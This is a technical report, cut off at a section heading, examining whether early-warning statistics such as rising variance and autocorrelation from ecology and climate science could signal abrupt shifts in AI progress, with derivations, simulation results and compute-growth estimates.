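# Time-scale separation and short time series when early-warning statistics are applied to AI progress

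## How early-warning statistics work and what they assume

Early-warning statistics are summary measures of a time series. Researchers treat a rise in them as a sign that the underlying system may soon shift abruptly from one state to another. The two main ones are the variance, which measures how widely the values scatter, and the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the one before it. Ecologists and climate scientists use them on lakes that might turn from clear to murky, on fisheries that might collapse and on climate records. They appeal to researchers because they require no detailed model of the system. If the theory holds, measurements alone can show that a system is losing its ability to recover from small disturbances.

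Some writers on AI now describe new capabilities in terms of thresholds and sudden transitions, which raises the question of whether the same statistics could warn of an abrupt change in AI. The theory requires two conditions that AI progress may not meet. First, the driver, which is the outside condition that pushes the system towards the shift, must change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers. For AI, the main driver is the computing power used in training. Second, the record must be long, with frequent measurements made the same way throughout.

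Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to physics, in work on magnets close to the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. In 1984, Wissel applied it to the kind of equations ecologists use. Carpenter and Brock showed in theory in 2006 that rising variance could precede a shift in a lake, and in 2008 Dakos and others found rising autocorrelation ahead of major climate shifts in the distant past.

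### A ball in a bowl

Suppose a ball sits at the bottom of a bowl full of syrup while someone keeps tapping the bowl at random. If the sides are steep, the ball returns to the bottom quickly, and the effect of one tap has mostly gone by the time the next one comes. If the bowl becomes shallower, the same taps push the ball further from the bottom and it takes longer to return, so it is still out of place from the last tap when the next one comes.

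As the bowl flattens, someone who could see only the ball would notice that it wanders more widely and that its position at each moment more closely resembles its position a moment earlier. Clarke et al. (2026) describe these changes as fluctuations that get larger and longer lived. Once the bowl is completely flat, nothing brings the ball back, and it rolls away into the next hollow.

Researchers call this increasingly slow recovery critical slowing down, and the whole method is based on it. Variance and autocorrelation matter only because they indirectly measure the depth of the bowl.

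### Recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review by a group at the University of Exeter, write the general case as

dx = f(x, p(t)) dt + σ dW

Here x is the state of the system, p is the driver, and f is the pull of the system's own dynamics on x. The term dW is white noise, a series of independent random nudges, and σ sets their size. If p changes slowly enough, one can treat it as fixed for the moment. The system then has a stable state x*, at which f is zero.

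Write y for the distance from that state, y = x − x*. For small y, a straight line is a good approximation to f, and its slope at a stable state is negative, because the pull points back towards x*. Call that slope −α. The equation becomes

dy = −αy dt + σ dW

and α is the recovery rate. Without noise, a disturbance y(0) would shrink as y(0)·exp(−αt). After a time 1/α the system has undone about 63% of it, and 1/α is therefore the recovery time.

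The variance follows in a few lines. Over a short step dt, y turns into y(1 − α dt) + σ dW. Square this and take the average. The noise in the new step has no connection with y, so the cross term averages to zero, while the square of dW averages to dt. The mean of y² thus changes by (−2α × mean of y² + σ²) dt. It stops changing when the two terms balance, which gives

variance = σ²/2α

For the autocorrelation, let Δ be the time between two measurements. The later value equals exp(−αΔ) times the earlier one, plus noise that arrived in between. Multiplying by the earlier value, averaging and dividing by the variance leaves

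lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−αΔ)

An analyst can also estimate the rate α from the series by fitting a model in which each value equals φ times the previous value plus noise, and then calculating α = −ln(φ)/Δ.

With σ = 1, one measurement a day and α = 1 per day, the system recovers in about a day, the variance is 0.5 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.37. If α falls to 0.1 per day, recovery takes ten days, the variance rises to 5 and the autocorrelation rises to 0.90. As α goes to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

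The formulas also show why analysts prefer to look at both statistics. The variance depends on σ as well as α, so stronger shocks will raise it even if the system's stability stays the same. The autocorrelation does not depend on σ, but it does depend on Δ, so changing the measurement frequency will change it even if the system has not changed.

How α falls on the way to the shift depends on the type of threshold. The usual assumption is a fold bifurcation, the point at which the stable state (the bottom of the bowl) meets an unstable one (the rim) and both vanish. Close to a fold, Du Plessis and colleagues use the equation dy = (ay² + bp) dt + σ dW, where a and b are constants and p now measures how far the driver still is from the threshold. Setting the bracket to zero gives the stable state, and the slope there gives

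α ≈ 2√|abp|

so the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance. This has an unwelcome consequence. When the driver has covered three quarters of the way to the threshold, α has only halved and the variance has only doubled. The fall from α = 1 to α = 0.1 in the example above is complete only at 99% of the way. Much of the signal therefore comes late.

### The standard procedure

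Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. They tried it on data from a simulation with a known threshold, in which a growing resource is grazed more and more heavily until it collapses.

The analyst begins by removing the trend. The stable state usually drifts as the driver changes, and a series that climbs steadily will show high autocorrelation whatever its stability, because neighbouring points have similar values. Dakos and colleagues fit a smooth curve with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each point with a weighted average of its neighbours, and then analyse the residuals, the differences between the data and the curve. The analyst has to judge how much to smooth, because a curve that follows the data too closely removes the slow fluctuations that contain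 the signal, while one that is too stiff leaves some of the trend in the residuals. Du Plessis and colleagues advise trying several detrending methods to see whether the result changes.

The analyst then moves a rolling window along the series one step at a time. Dakos and colleagues use a window half the length of the series. The window must be long enough to give a decent estimate of the statistic, but short enough to leave many positions, because a trend can show only across those positions. A series of 200 points with a window of 100 gives 101 positions. At each position, the analyst computes the variance (or its square root, the standard deviation) and the lag-1 autocorrelation of the residuals inside the window. The successive values of each statistic form a new series.

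Kendall's tau is the usual measure of whether the new series rises. It is the number of pairs of window positions in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which the later value is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A statistic that rises at every step has a tau of 1, one that falls at every step has a tau of −1, and one with no overall trend has a tau near 0.

A high tau can arise by chance, though. In the example just given, each window shares 99 of its 100 points with the next, so the new series moves smoothly and can drift upwards for a long stretch. The standard significance tests for tau are misleading here because they assume independent values. The analyst instead generates surrogate series, artificial data that share chosen properties of the real record but contain no approaching shift, and runs the whole procedure on each. If only 2% of the surrogates reach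 the tau of the real series, chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is hard to decide which properties of the record the surrogates should preserve. The most common method splits the record into waves of different frequencies, scrambles their timing while keeping the strength of each, and adds them back together, which preserves the overall autocorrelation. Another method cuts the record into blocks and draws from them at random. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that the first method may be the wrong baseline when a record has gaps.

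Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that even a clean positive result is evidence only of an approach to instability and does not give the date, size or nature of the change.

### Bifurcation, noise and speed

This applies to only one of three ways a system can tip. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slowly changing driver removes the stable state, so the bowl flattens and the ball rolls off. In noise-induced tipping, the bowl keeps its shape, but one unusually hard knock or an unlucky run of knocks throws the ball over the rim. In rate-induced tipping, the bowl always has a stable bottom, but the driver moves it sideways so fast that the ball ends up outside. In theory, critical slowing down reliably precedes only bifurcation-induced tipping. A hard knock can come at any time, and a system that tips because of the speed of change may never have had a low recovery rate.

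### Four hypotheses

Users of these statistics often leave their assumptions unstated, and Du Plessis and colleagues have written them down as four hypotheses. In slightly simpler words:

- The shift comes from slow passage through a bifurcation, at which a stable equilibrium loses its stability.
- The noise is simple (typically white) and weak enough for the straight-line approximation to hold until the shift is near.
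- There are enough data, of good enough quality and from frequent enough sampling, to estimate the recovery rate.
- The system is close enough to the bifurcation for the simplified equation to apply, and the driver changes slowly and with a consistent trend.

If a system violates any of these assumptions, the result can be a missed warning or a false one. Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system satisfies the assumptions.

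The hypothesis about the bifurcation has attracted the most counterexamples. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected models in which slowing down occurs without a shift, or a shift without slowing down. In one, a fast-growing prey population collapses when predation passes a threshold. Before the collapse, its variance falls while its autocorrelation rises, so an analyst who watched only the variance would have concluded that things were improving. In another, the prey population responds smoothly to predation, with no bifurcation, yet both statistics rise. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes accordingly treat the signals as necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition. Even "necessary" seems too strong, because the same review includes cases where recovery speeds up before the shift.

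The derivation above requires each random disturbance to be independent of the last. If the disturbances are correlated over time, as when a lake has a run of bad years, some of that correlation shows up in the autocorrelation of the record. An increase in the correlation between disturbances would then look like critical slowing down. Corrections exist, but they require the analyst to model the disturbances too.

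The spacing and quality of the measurements matter as well as their number. Suppose again that α is 1 per day, but that measurements come every ten days. The autocorrelation is then exp(−10), about 0.00005, which is too small to distinguish from zero in any real record. The effect of a disturbance has faded by the next measurement. Dakos and colleagues note that many monitoring programmes space their samples precisely to avoid autocorrelation, and so discard what the method needs. Quality matters because the analyst is studying the residuals, which other users throw away as scatter, and measurement error also ends up in the residuals.

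Early-warning statistics assume a slow, steady driver for two reasons. The formulas treat the bowl as fixed, which requires the driver to move slowly enough for the variance to settle at σ²/2α. Extrapolating the trend also assumes that the driver keeps moving steadily. Du Plessis and colleagues show that this extrapolation fails when the driver reverses direction or suddenly changes speed, even for a true bifurcation.

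This report examines two of these assumptions, that the driver changes slowly and steadily and that there is enough data. Published figures on training compute, model releases and benchmarks bear directly on both. Whether AI progress has a stable state at all is much more speculative, and a critic could reasonably reject the method on that ground alone. But that question matters much less in practice if the statistics could not work even with a stable state and a bifurcation ahead.

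### Why anyone would try this on AI

The motive for applying early-warning statistics to AI progress is mostly an analogy. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare the appearance of new abilities in AI to water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature. They point out that a model's average prediction error in training falls smoothly as developers add data and compute, while particular abilities can seem to arrive all at once. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where previous models had solved 2%. This is weak evidence for a bifurcation, because it compares successive models on a single test, and a steep but smooth rise would look the same.

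Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that critical slowing down classically belongs to continuous phase transitions, such as a magnet gradually losing its magnetism. Freezing and boiling are discontinuous transitions, where slowing down appears only at the limit beyond which the old phase cannot remain even temporarily stable. Water in an ordinary kettle boils long before it reaches that limit. So even if AI capabilities arrive like boiling water, there is no particular reason to expect the variance to give a warning.

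Kolt and colleagues want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model), when waiting for the full results could do far more harm. They do not propose early-warning statistics.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives an explicit model in which an AI system stays in a safe state until a control parameter crosses a threshold, then jumps to a harmful one. Perrier suggests compute as one possible parameter. The model is a toy and contains no early-warning statistic. The parameter varies at random instead of rising over time, so there is no approach to the threshold during which a statistic could rise. The working example, a fold with the potential x³ − cx, where c is the control parameter, also lacks the safe state. This potential has no minimum when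 c is below zero, so Perrier has to assume the safe state separately.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data. It allows for rapid acceleration and for surprises on narrow tasks, but holds that performance almost never leaps from chance to above 90% in one iteration of scaling. If that is right, there may be no jump for an early-warning statistic to detect, and any alarm would be false.

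In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) comes closer to asking for signals of this kind, though for a different system. She contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic instability, weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She argues that the complexity of this process, which might seem to make it impossible to track, is a reason to build monitoring that can "identify early warning signals of system destabilization". A footnote lists finding such signals among the open questions. She doesn't specify what to measure in either place.

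Her picture of weakening resilience fits the ball in the bowl fairly well, but the bowl stands for society's markets and its political and military institutions. Rising variance in a power grid's output, for example, would be close to the kind of signal she proposes. The scores of the best AI models are a different kind of data, and her argument gives no reason to expect the signal in them.

The method can work outside natural systems. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, used critical slowing down to track drones as they approached instability, without a model of the drone. They suggest using it for reactors and self-driving cars too. But drones are a favourable case, because their controllers are designed to return them to a stable state and their sensors can take many readings during a single recovery.

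An early-warning statistic measures how a score fluctuates around its trend, regardless of the score's level. The phrase "early warning" has other meanings in AI policy, and two of them are easy to confuse with this one. The first refers to milestone "canaries", which are achievements that experts pick out in advance because several later advances depend on them, so people should expect more advances once a system reaches one. The second refers to capability tests for which developers set an alarm level somewhat below the level they consider dangerous, so that they have time to respond. Both methods track what AI systems can do, and both require someone to decide beforehand which abilities matter.

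As of October 2026, no published study seems to have computed variance or autocorrelation on a frontier series (the dates and scores of the models that set a new record on some measure). A forum post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, argues that benchmark scores reveal new abilities late and proposes watching for them inside a single training run.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closest to a statistical alarm on model scores. It combines many benchmarks into one long series of capability scores and looks for accelerations in it. The paper describes its detection method as fairly ad hoc, reports a high rate of false positives on synthetic data, and recommends more principled methods from the time-series literature. The early-warning statistics described above are not an obvious fit, because the standard procedure begins by removing the trend, and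 an acceleration is a change in the trend.

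## Why the driver must change slowly compared with recovery

The formulas σ²/2α and exp(−αΔ) hold only for a system that has had time to settle. If the driver changes substantially before the system has recovered from its last few disturbances, the formulas don't apply, however good the data are.

### The time-scale ratio

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, state the requirement as an ordering of three times:

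time scale of the noise ≪ recovery time ≪ time scale of the driver

The sign ≪ means "much shorter than". If the noise changes much faster than the system recovers, one can treat the noise as a series of independent nudges. If the system recovers much faster than the driver changes the system's stability, it stays close to the settled state that the formulas describe. The time-scale ratio is the recovery time divided by the driver's time scale, and early-warning theory requires this ratio to be far below 1.

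The driver's time scale is the time over which the driver changes the recovery rate. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimate it as the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the driver's speed, which is the time left at the present pace. The driver's growth rate in its own units is a poor guide to this time scale. Suppose a driver doubles every year and the system recovers from a disturbance in a month. If the threshold is 20 doublings away, the driver needs 20 years to reach it, and the ratio of recovery time to the driver's time scale is about 0.004. If the threshold is a tenth of a doubling away, the driver needs about five weeks and the ratio is above 0.8. So for AI, one would need to know how growth in training compute affects stability, as well as how fast compute grows.

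Near a fold, the ratio has a simple form. Take the equation

dx/dt = p − x²

where p is the remaining distance to the threshold and falls at a constant speed v. The stable state is x* = √p and the recovery rate is α = 2√p. The recovery time is then 1/(2√p), the time left is p/v, and dividing one by the other gives

time-scale ratio = v / (2p^(3/2))

(At its present rate of decline, α would reach zero after 2p/v, so the time left measures the change in stability up to a factor of two.)

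The ratio rises steeply as p shrinks, because recovery takes longer while less time remains. It is 8 times its starting value when the driver has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold, and 1,000 times at 99%. The ratio passes 1 before the driver reaches the threshold, however slowly the driver changes.

This makes the signal's late arrival a more serious problem. If a system starts with a recovery time of one day, keeping the ratio below 0.1 until the recovery rate falls to a tenth of its starting value requires a starting ratio below 0.0001. The driver would then have to take at least 10,000 days, or 27 years, to reach the threshold. If an analyst followed the recovery rate only to half its starting value, the driver would have to take at least 80 days, but the variance would only have doubled when the recovery rate reached that level.

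Slow noise is also a problem. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out the case in which each disturbance lasts about 1/β. The variance becomes σ²/(2αβ(α + β)), which still grows without limit as α goes to zero, and faster than before. But the autocorrelation is high from the start, so neighbouring values carry less independent information and the analyst needs a longer window than a fast driver allows.

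### Lagging behind the stable state

When the driver moves, the stable state moves with it and the system has to follow. It can only do so by lagging behind, because at the stable state itself there is no pull. In the fold equation, the stable state √p moves at speed v/(2√p). The pull on the system is roughly the recovery rate times the lag. Setting the two equal gives

lag = v/(4p)

which is also the leading correction that Zhu, Kuske and Erneux (2014), in *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing*, give for this equation. As a share of √p, the lag is half the time-scale ratio. At a ratio of 0.01 nobody would notice it, while at a ratio of 0.5 the system is a quarter of the way out of place.

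Real lags can be very long. van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, cite fragmented forests in England that had not reached their new equilibrium after 1,000 years, and Swedish grasslands whose plant diversity still reflects how connected the habitat was 10 to 100 years earlier.

A system that used to keep pace with its driver can also start to lag behind. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a driver that changes slowly for a long time and then accelerates, like global temperature over the past millennium. The system stays close to its stable state while the driver is slow, then falls far behind when the driver speeds up. A long calm record is therefore not evidence that the driver is still slow compared with recovery.

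### What the lag does to variance and autocorrelation

A fast driver weakens the warning signs. A lagging system sits at a point where the bowl is steeper than at the current stable state, so it recovers faster than the formula predicts. In the fold equation, this raises the effective recovery rate by a fraction equal to half the time-scale ratio. The variance also takes time to grow to its new level, which lowers it by a further quarter of the ratio. To a first approximation, the variance therefore falls short of σ²/2α by three quarters of the ratio, or 7.5% when the ratio is 0.1.

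Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime*, calculated the errors without assuming that the ratio is small. They solved the equation for how the probability distribution of the state changes over time, which avoids the chance errors of a single simulated series. The driver started at p = 4 and moved towards the threshold at a speed of 0.1, 0.5 or 2.5. By the formula above, the starting ratios are about 0.006, 0.03 and 0.16.

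When the driver moved at the highest speed, the true recovery rate was well above the value that the fixed-driver formulas give, and the true variance was well below it. The gap was smaller at the middle speed. At the lowest speed the error changed sign, because most of it now came from a different approximation. The formulas assume that the pull towards the bottom of the bowl grows in proportion to the ball's distance from it, but a real bowl becomes gentler towards the rim, so the ball wanders further than they predict. Strong noise makes that error worse.

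So assuming a settled system overestimates variance and autocorrelation, while the straight-line approximation underestimates them. These errors may not cancel out, and Ritchie and Sieber warn that it is hard to judge which will dominate when the noise is large and the driver changes quickly. If the error from assuming a settled system dominates, an analyst who sees a modest variance will infer too high a recovery rate and conclude that the threshold is further away than it is.

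### Detrending and rolling windows

Ritchie and Sieber could calculate the true variance at each moment. Someone with a single record has to remove the trend and estimate the variance over a window, and both steps rely on the driver changing slowly compared with recovery.

Detrending separates slow movement from fast movement, on the assumption that the driver causes the slow movement and the fast movement is fluctuation around the stable state. Smoothing over a month or two separates them cleanly if fluctuations last a day and the driver takes years to change, but no smoothing window can separate them if both take about a year. The problem gets worse near the threshold, because critical slowing down makes the fluctuations slower and harder to distinguish from the trend.

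Even if a model gave the stable state, subtracting it from the record would leave the lag in the residuals, and the lag can easily be larger than the fluctuations. Another of Lohmann's simulations uses a standard fold in which the driver moves from p = 1 to p = −1 in 15 units of time, with noise of σ = 0.05. For this simulation, the formulas above give a typical fluctuation of 0.025 and a lag of 0.033 at the start. When p has fallen to 0.25, they give a typical fluctuation of 0.035 and a lag of 0.133.

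The window must be long compared with the recovery time, so that it contains many recoveries, and short compared with the driver's time scale, so that stability hardly changes inside it. When the two time scales are nearly equal, no window can be both. Lohmann used a window of 2 time units. At p = 0.25 the recovery time is 1, so the window holds only about two recoveries, but the driver covers more than half of that remaining distance during it. The result averages over a range of stabilities and describes the middle of the window better than the end. With the customary window of half the record, the reading is out of date by about a quarter of the record's length.

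Lohmann compared the statistics under ideal and realistic conditions. He first calculated the variance and autocorrelation across 10,000 runs at each moment, which requires no window. Both rose strongly just before the system tipped, but long after the driver had passed the threshold. They rose far less when he estimated them from each run separately with the rolling window, after subtracting the exact noise-free path. They rose even less when he instead removed a straight line within each window, as an analyst who did not know the path might do.

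With these parameters, the ratio starts low, at about 0.07. But it is above 0.5 by the time the driver has covered three quarters of the distance, and it reaches 1 at 84%. The time scales are therefore poorly separated in the same stretch where, in theory, most of the signal should appear.

### Tipping after the threshold

In Lohmann's runs, the warning came after the threshold because the shift also came after it. When the stable state disappears, the system is still lagging behind it and the pull away is at first very weak, so the system stays nearby while the driver keeps changing.

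For the fold equation, the delay follows a two-thirds power law. Zhu and colleagues give the point at which the state runs away as

p = −2.338 · v^(2/3)

The exponent of 2/3 comes from the time-scale ratio, v/(2p^(3/2)). The ratio equals 1 when p = (v/2)^(2/3), which is the distance from the threshold at which the system can no longer keep up with the driver. The overshoot past the threshold scales in the same way, so an eightfold increase in speed makes it four times as large, although the driver covers it in half the time. At a speed of 0.0025, which Zhu and colleagues use for illustration, the system tips at p = −0.043, about 17 time units after crossing the threshold. At Lohmann's speed of 2/15, the formula gives p = −0.61. By then the driver has gone well over half as far past the threshold as it travelled to reach it.

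Zhu and colleagues cite several physical experiments that confirm the law. *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018) is a more recent laboratory study of a delay at another type of threshold. It describes 100 upward and 100 downward ramps of the fuel mixture in a combustion experiment. During the upward ramps, the system stayed in its low-amplitude state at settings where it would also have visited a second state if given time to settle.

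Noise has the opposite effect, because a chance run of shocks can tip the system before the driver reaches the threshold. Whether a system tips early or late therefore depends on the driver's speed relative to the strength of the noise. In one of Ritchie and Sieber's examples, the driver moves very slowly from p = 1 to p = 0.25 and never reaches the threshold, yet about 80% of runs tip. The time-scale ratio stays below 0.04 throughout. A small ratio does not guarantee a useful warning, and a very slow driver gives noise more time to tip the system.

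When a shift is delayed, the system may never tip if the driver reverses soon enough after crossing the threshold. Van der Bolt and colleagues compare this to catching the system in free fall. But the delay can also make a system that is already past its threshold look as if it were at rest.

### How small the ratio has to be

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, estimated the ratio for parts of the climate system that may have tipping points. They divided published time scales for each part by 50 years, roughly the time the planet would take to warm another degree under current policies.

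| Part of the climate system | Time-scale ratio | Its own time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Convection in the southern polar gyre | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 years |
| Permafrost in the boreal zone | 0.2 to 6 | 10 to 300 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 0.3 to 6 | 15 to 300 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 1 to 4 | 50 to 200 years |
| Ice sheet of West Antarctica | 10 to 260 | 500 to 13,000 years |
| Ice sheet of Greenland | 20 to 300 | 1,000 to 15,000 years |

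Clarke and colleagues call these estimates crude, and the 50-year figure is the weakest part. It describes the growth of warming in degrees, but the theory uses the time over which warming changes the recovery rate. For a system whose threshold is four degrees away, the driver's time scale would be closer to 200 years, and the ratio would be a quarter of the value in the table. The ratio would still be far above 1 for the ice sheets and between about 0.08 and 1.5 for the Atlantic circulation.

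To find out what ratio the statistics can tolerate, Clarke and colleagues simulated a fold with ratios from 0.001 to 10. For each setting they generated 5,000 series approaching the threshold and compared them with series in which the driver stayed fixed. They scored each statistic by how well it told the two groups apart, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Variance and autocorrelation had skill only at ratios below about 0.1, and that was with the best choice of window. With a poor choice, the limit could fall below 0.01. (Statistics taken across many places at one moment kept some skill at ratios near 1, provided the places influenced each other only weakly.)

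The limit of 0.1 applies to a ratio that Clarke and colleagues hold fixed for the whole run, so it does not account for recovery slowing near the threshold. In their model, the recovery rate falls by almost three quarters by the end of the record, when the driver has covered 90% of the distance to the threshold. Over the same period, recovery time divided by the time left before the threshold rises from about 0.075 to 2.7. Even when the fixed ratio is within the limit, at 0.1, the last part of the record therefore breaks the assumption that the driver changes slowly compared with recovery.

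### Two simulation studies that seem to disagree

Van der Bolt and colleagues varied the system's speed and held the driver's constant. Their main model represents a resource that collapses under growing harvests. They ran it 100 times at each setting, took the 2,500 points before each shift, and computed the statistics in a window of half that length. A run counted as a detection if its Kendall's tau exceeded 97.5% of the values from surrogate series.

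The meaning of ε differs between these papers. Van der Bolt and colleagues use it for the response speed of the system, so a high ε is favourable. Clarke and colleagues use it for the time-scale ratio, so a high ε is unfavourable. Ritchie and Sieber use it for the speed of the driver.

At a response speed of 0.2, the slowest in the main results, autocorrelation detected the shift in 42% of runs. It did so in 65% of runs at a speed of 0.4, 82% at 0.6, and around 90% at 0.8 and 1. The standard deviation did about equally well. Detection was less reliable in slower systems, even though every series had the same number of points, because those points contain fewer recoveries. The autocorrelation of a slow system also starts closer to 1, which leaves less room for it to rise.

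In a second experiment, van der Bolt and colleagues kept the system fixed and varied the driver's speed. At the highest speed, the signal was detected in 60% to 68% of runs, depending on the statistic. At the lowest speed, one-eighth as fast, it was detected in all runs. Faster driving also produced shorter records, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of record length. When they held constant the number of data points in the period of declining resilience, faster driving still made the signal harder to detect.

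Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, found the opposite for series of fixed length. They simulated two harvested populations, one collapsing at a fold and the other at a transcritical bifurcation, where the population declines to zero without a sudden jump in its stable state. The harvest rate rose at one of ten speeds or stayed constant, with 100 runs each. Faster driving gave stronger signals when they analysed only the last 240 or so points before each collapse, but slower driving gave stronger signals when they used each series from start to collapse. The one exception was the standard deviation in the transcritical model, where speed made little difference.

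The two studies conflict less than it appears, because "fixed length" means different things in them. Clements and Ozgul fixed the number of points at a constant sampling interval, so the points cover a larger share of the approach to the fold when the driver moves faster. With their parameter values, the fold lies at a harvest rate of about 25. At the highest speed, 0.1 per step, the population reaches it in about 250 steps, so 240 points span almost the whole approach. At the lowest, 0.01 per step, they span only the last tenth. Leaving noise aside, the recovery rate has already fallen to about a third of its original value when that record begins, so the record misses most of the decline. Clements and Ozgul give much the same explanation, that the statistics depend on how much stability changes within the record.

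In the check by van der Bolt and colleagues, by contrast, the fixed number of points covers the whole decline at every speed. A fast driver therefore no longer has the advantage of showing more of the approach, but it still has the disadvantage of giving the system less time to recover.

Even the fastest driving in Clements and Ozgul's fold model is slow compared with recovery. The population recovers in about one time step and the threshold is 250 steps away, so the starting ratio is about 0.004, well inside the region where Clarke and colleagues found skill. Clements and Ozgul's result is good evidence that, when driving is slow, a short record benefits from a driver that moves far enough to change something. It doesn't support the idea that fast driving helps when the ratio is near 1.

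Which design is the better guide depends on whether the observer is using data that exist today or will keep monitoring until the collapse. Clements and Ozgul point out that the length of the record for a population that has not yet collapsed depends on when monitoring began, so their fixed-length result applies to the first case. If monitoring continues until the collapse, a faster driver shortens the record, and both studies then find a weaker signal. They also found that with a constant harvest rate and only 240 points, Kendall's tau scattered widely around zero, so a strong trend in a short record may be due to chance.

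### Measuring the wrong variable

In all of these simulations, the analyst can directly measure the quantity that is losing stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examined the case where the measured quantity mixes that one with another whose fluctuations never change. The mixture still shows the full signal in the limit, because the variance from the destabilizing quantity grows without bound, but the steady part can hide the signal before then.

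Near a fold, a driver that is slow enough when the measured variance comes only from the critical quantity may be far too fast when some of it comes from other sources. Suppose an analyst notices a change once the total variance has risen by 50%. If all the variance comes from the critical quantity, this happens when the driver has covered 56% of the distance to the fold and the time-scale ratio has grown to about 3 times its starting value. If only a tenth of the variance comes from the critical quantity at the start, that part has to grow sixfold. This takes until 97% of the distance, when the ratio has grown to 216 times its starting value.

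Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also looked at systems with inertia, like a heavy ball that can overshoot the bottom of its bowl. The variance of the ball's position grows as the threshold approaches, but the variance of its velocity stays constant, so someone who measured only velocity would miss this warning. Lohmann gives a practical example from the Atlantic circulation, where the obvious measure is the volume of water transported. In several climate models, that volume shows no early-warning signal before a collapse. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the driver is slow.

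### Reconstructing the stable state

If the lag causes much of the trouble, one remedy is to estimate where the stable state is and analyse that instead of the system's actual position. *An early warning indicator for tipping in a strongly forced system* (Parry, Ritchie and Cox, 2026) proposes reconstructing this "quasi-equilibrium", the state in which the system would settle if the driver stopped. The paper reports that the variance of the reconstructed state rises ahead of the threshold in both fast and slow systems under strong driving. It also uses the reconstruction to locate the threshold for a slow system that has already crossed it but has not yet tipped, which is where the usual statistics do worst.

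A simple example shows why this is possible in principle. If a system moves towards its stable state at a rate proportional to the distance, then

x* = x + (recovery time) × dx/dt

so its position and speed together give the stable state, provided one knows the recovery time. In another abstract on the method, Parry, in *An early warning indicator for tipping points in strongly forced systems*, adds that the standard deviation of the reconstructed state grows in proportion to 1/(t_crit − t)^k. Here t_crit is the moment at which the driver crosses the threshold, and k depends on the type of bifurcation. Fitting this curve yields an estimate of t_crit without further knowledge of the system's parameters. Both abstracts describe the growth as exponential, although the formula is a power law, which rises more slowly at first and then shoots up at a definite time.

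Neither abstract reports a false-alarm rate or a test on field data, so it is too early to say how well the method would work outside simulations. In the simple version above, the estimate depends on the speed dx/dt, calculated from differences between successive measurements. Taking differences magnifies measurement error, and the estimate then multiplies that error by the recovery time, so the error is largest in systems that recover slowly, where the remedy is most needed.

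## How fast AI development is driven and what could count as recovery

Calculating the time-scale ratio for AI progress requires a recovery time and the time over which the driver changes the system's stability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, publishes good estimates of how fast training compute grows. But nobody has shown how compute affects the stability of AI progress or measured a recovery rate for AI progress. The most one can do is calculate the ratio under different sets of assumptions, and plausible ones give values from below 0.001 to about 8.

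### Growth in compute and efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and rises by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The 90% interval for the growth factor is 4 to 6 a year, which makes it far more certain than the other numbers in the calculation.

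Developers also learn to reach the same performance with less compute, and estimates of how fast they do so vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3 times a year from the falling cost of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds somewhat higher gains than earlier work.

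At the high end of the estimates, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This measures how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match existing capabilities. They can train on the outputs of stronger models, so the estimate may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

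Anson Ho reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found a range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from day to day. The main problem is the data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks stop being informative too soon to show a long trend.

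Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of "effective compute", which is 15-fold a year if efficiency improves 3-fold, and 50-fold with Ho's figure of 10-fold. But some of the measured efficiency gain results from growth in compute, so the gain would shrink if compute stopped growing. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a small scale, and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger.

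### Two readings of the driver's time scale

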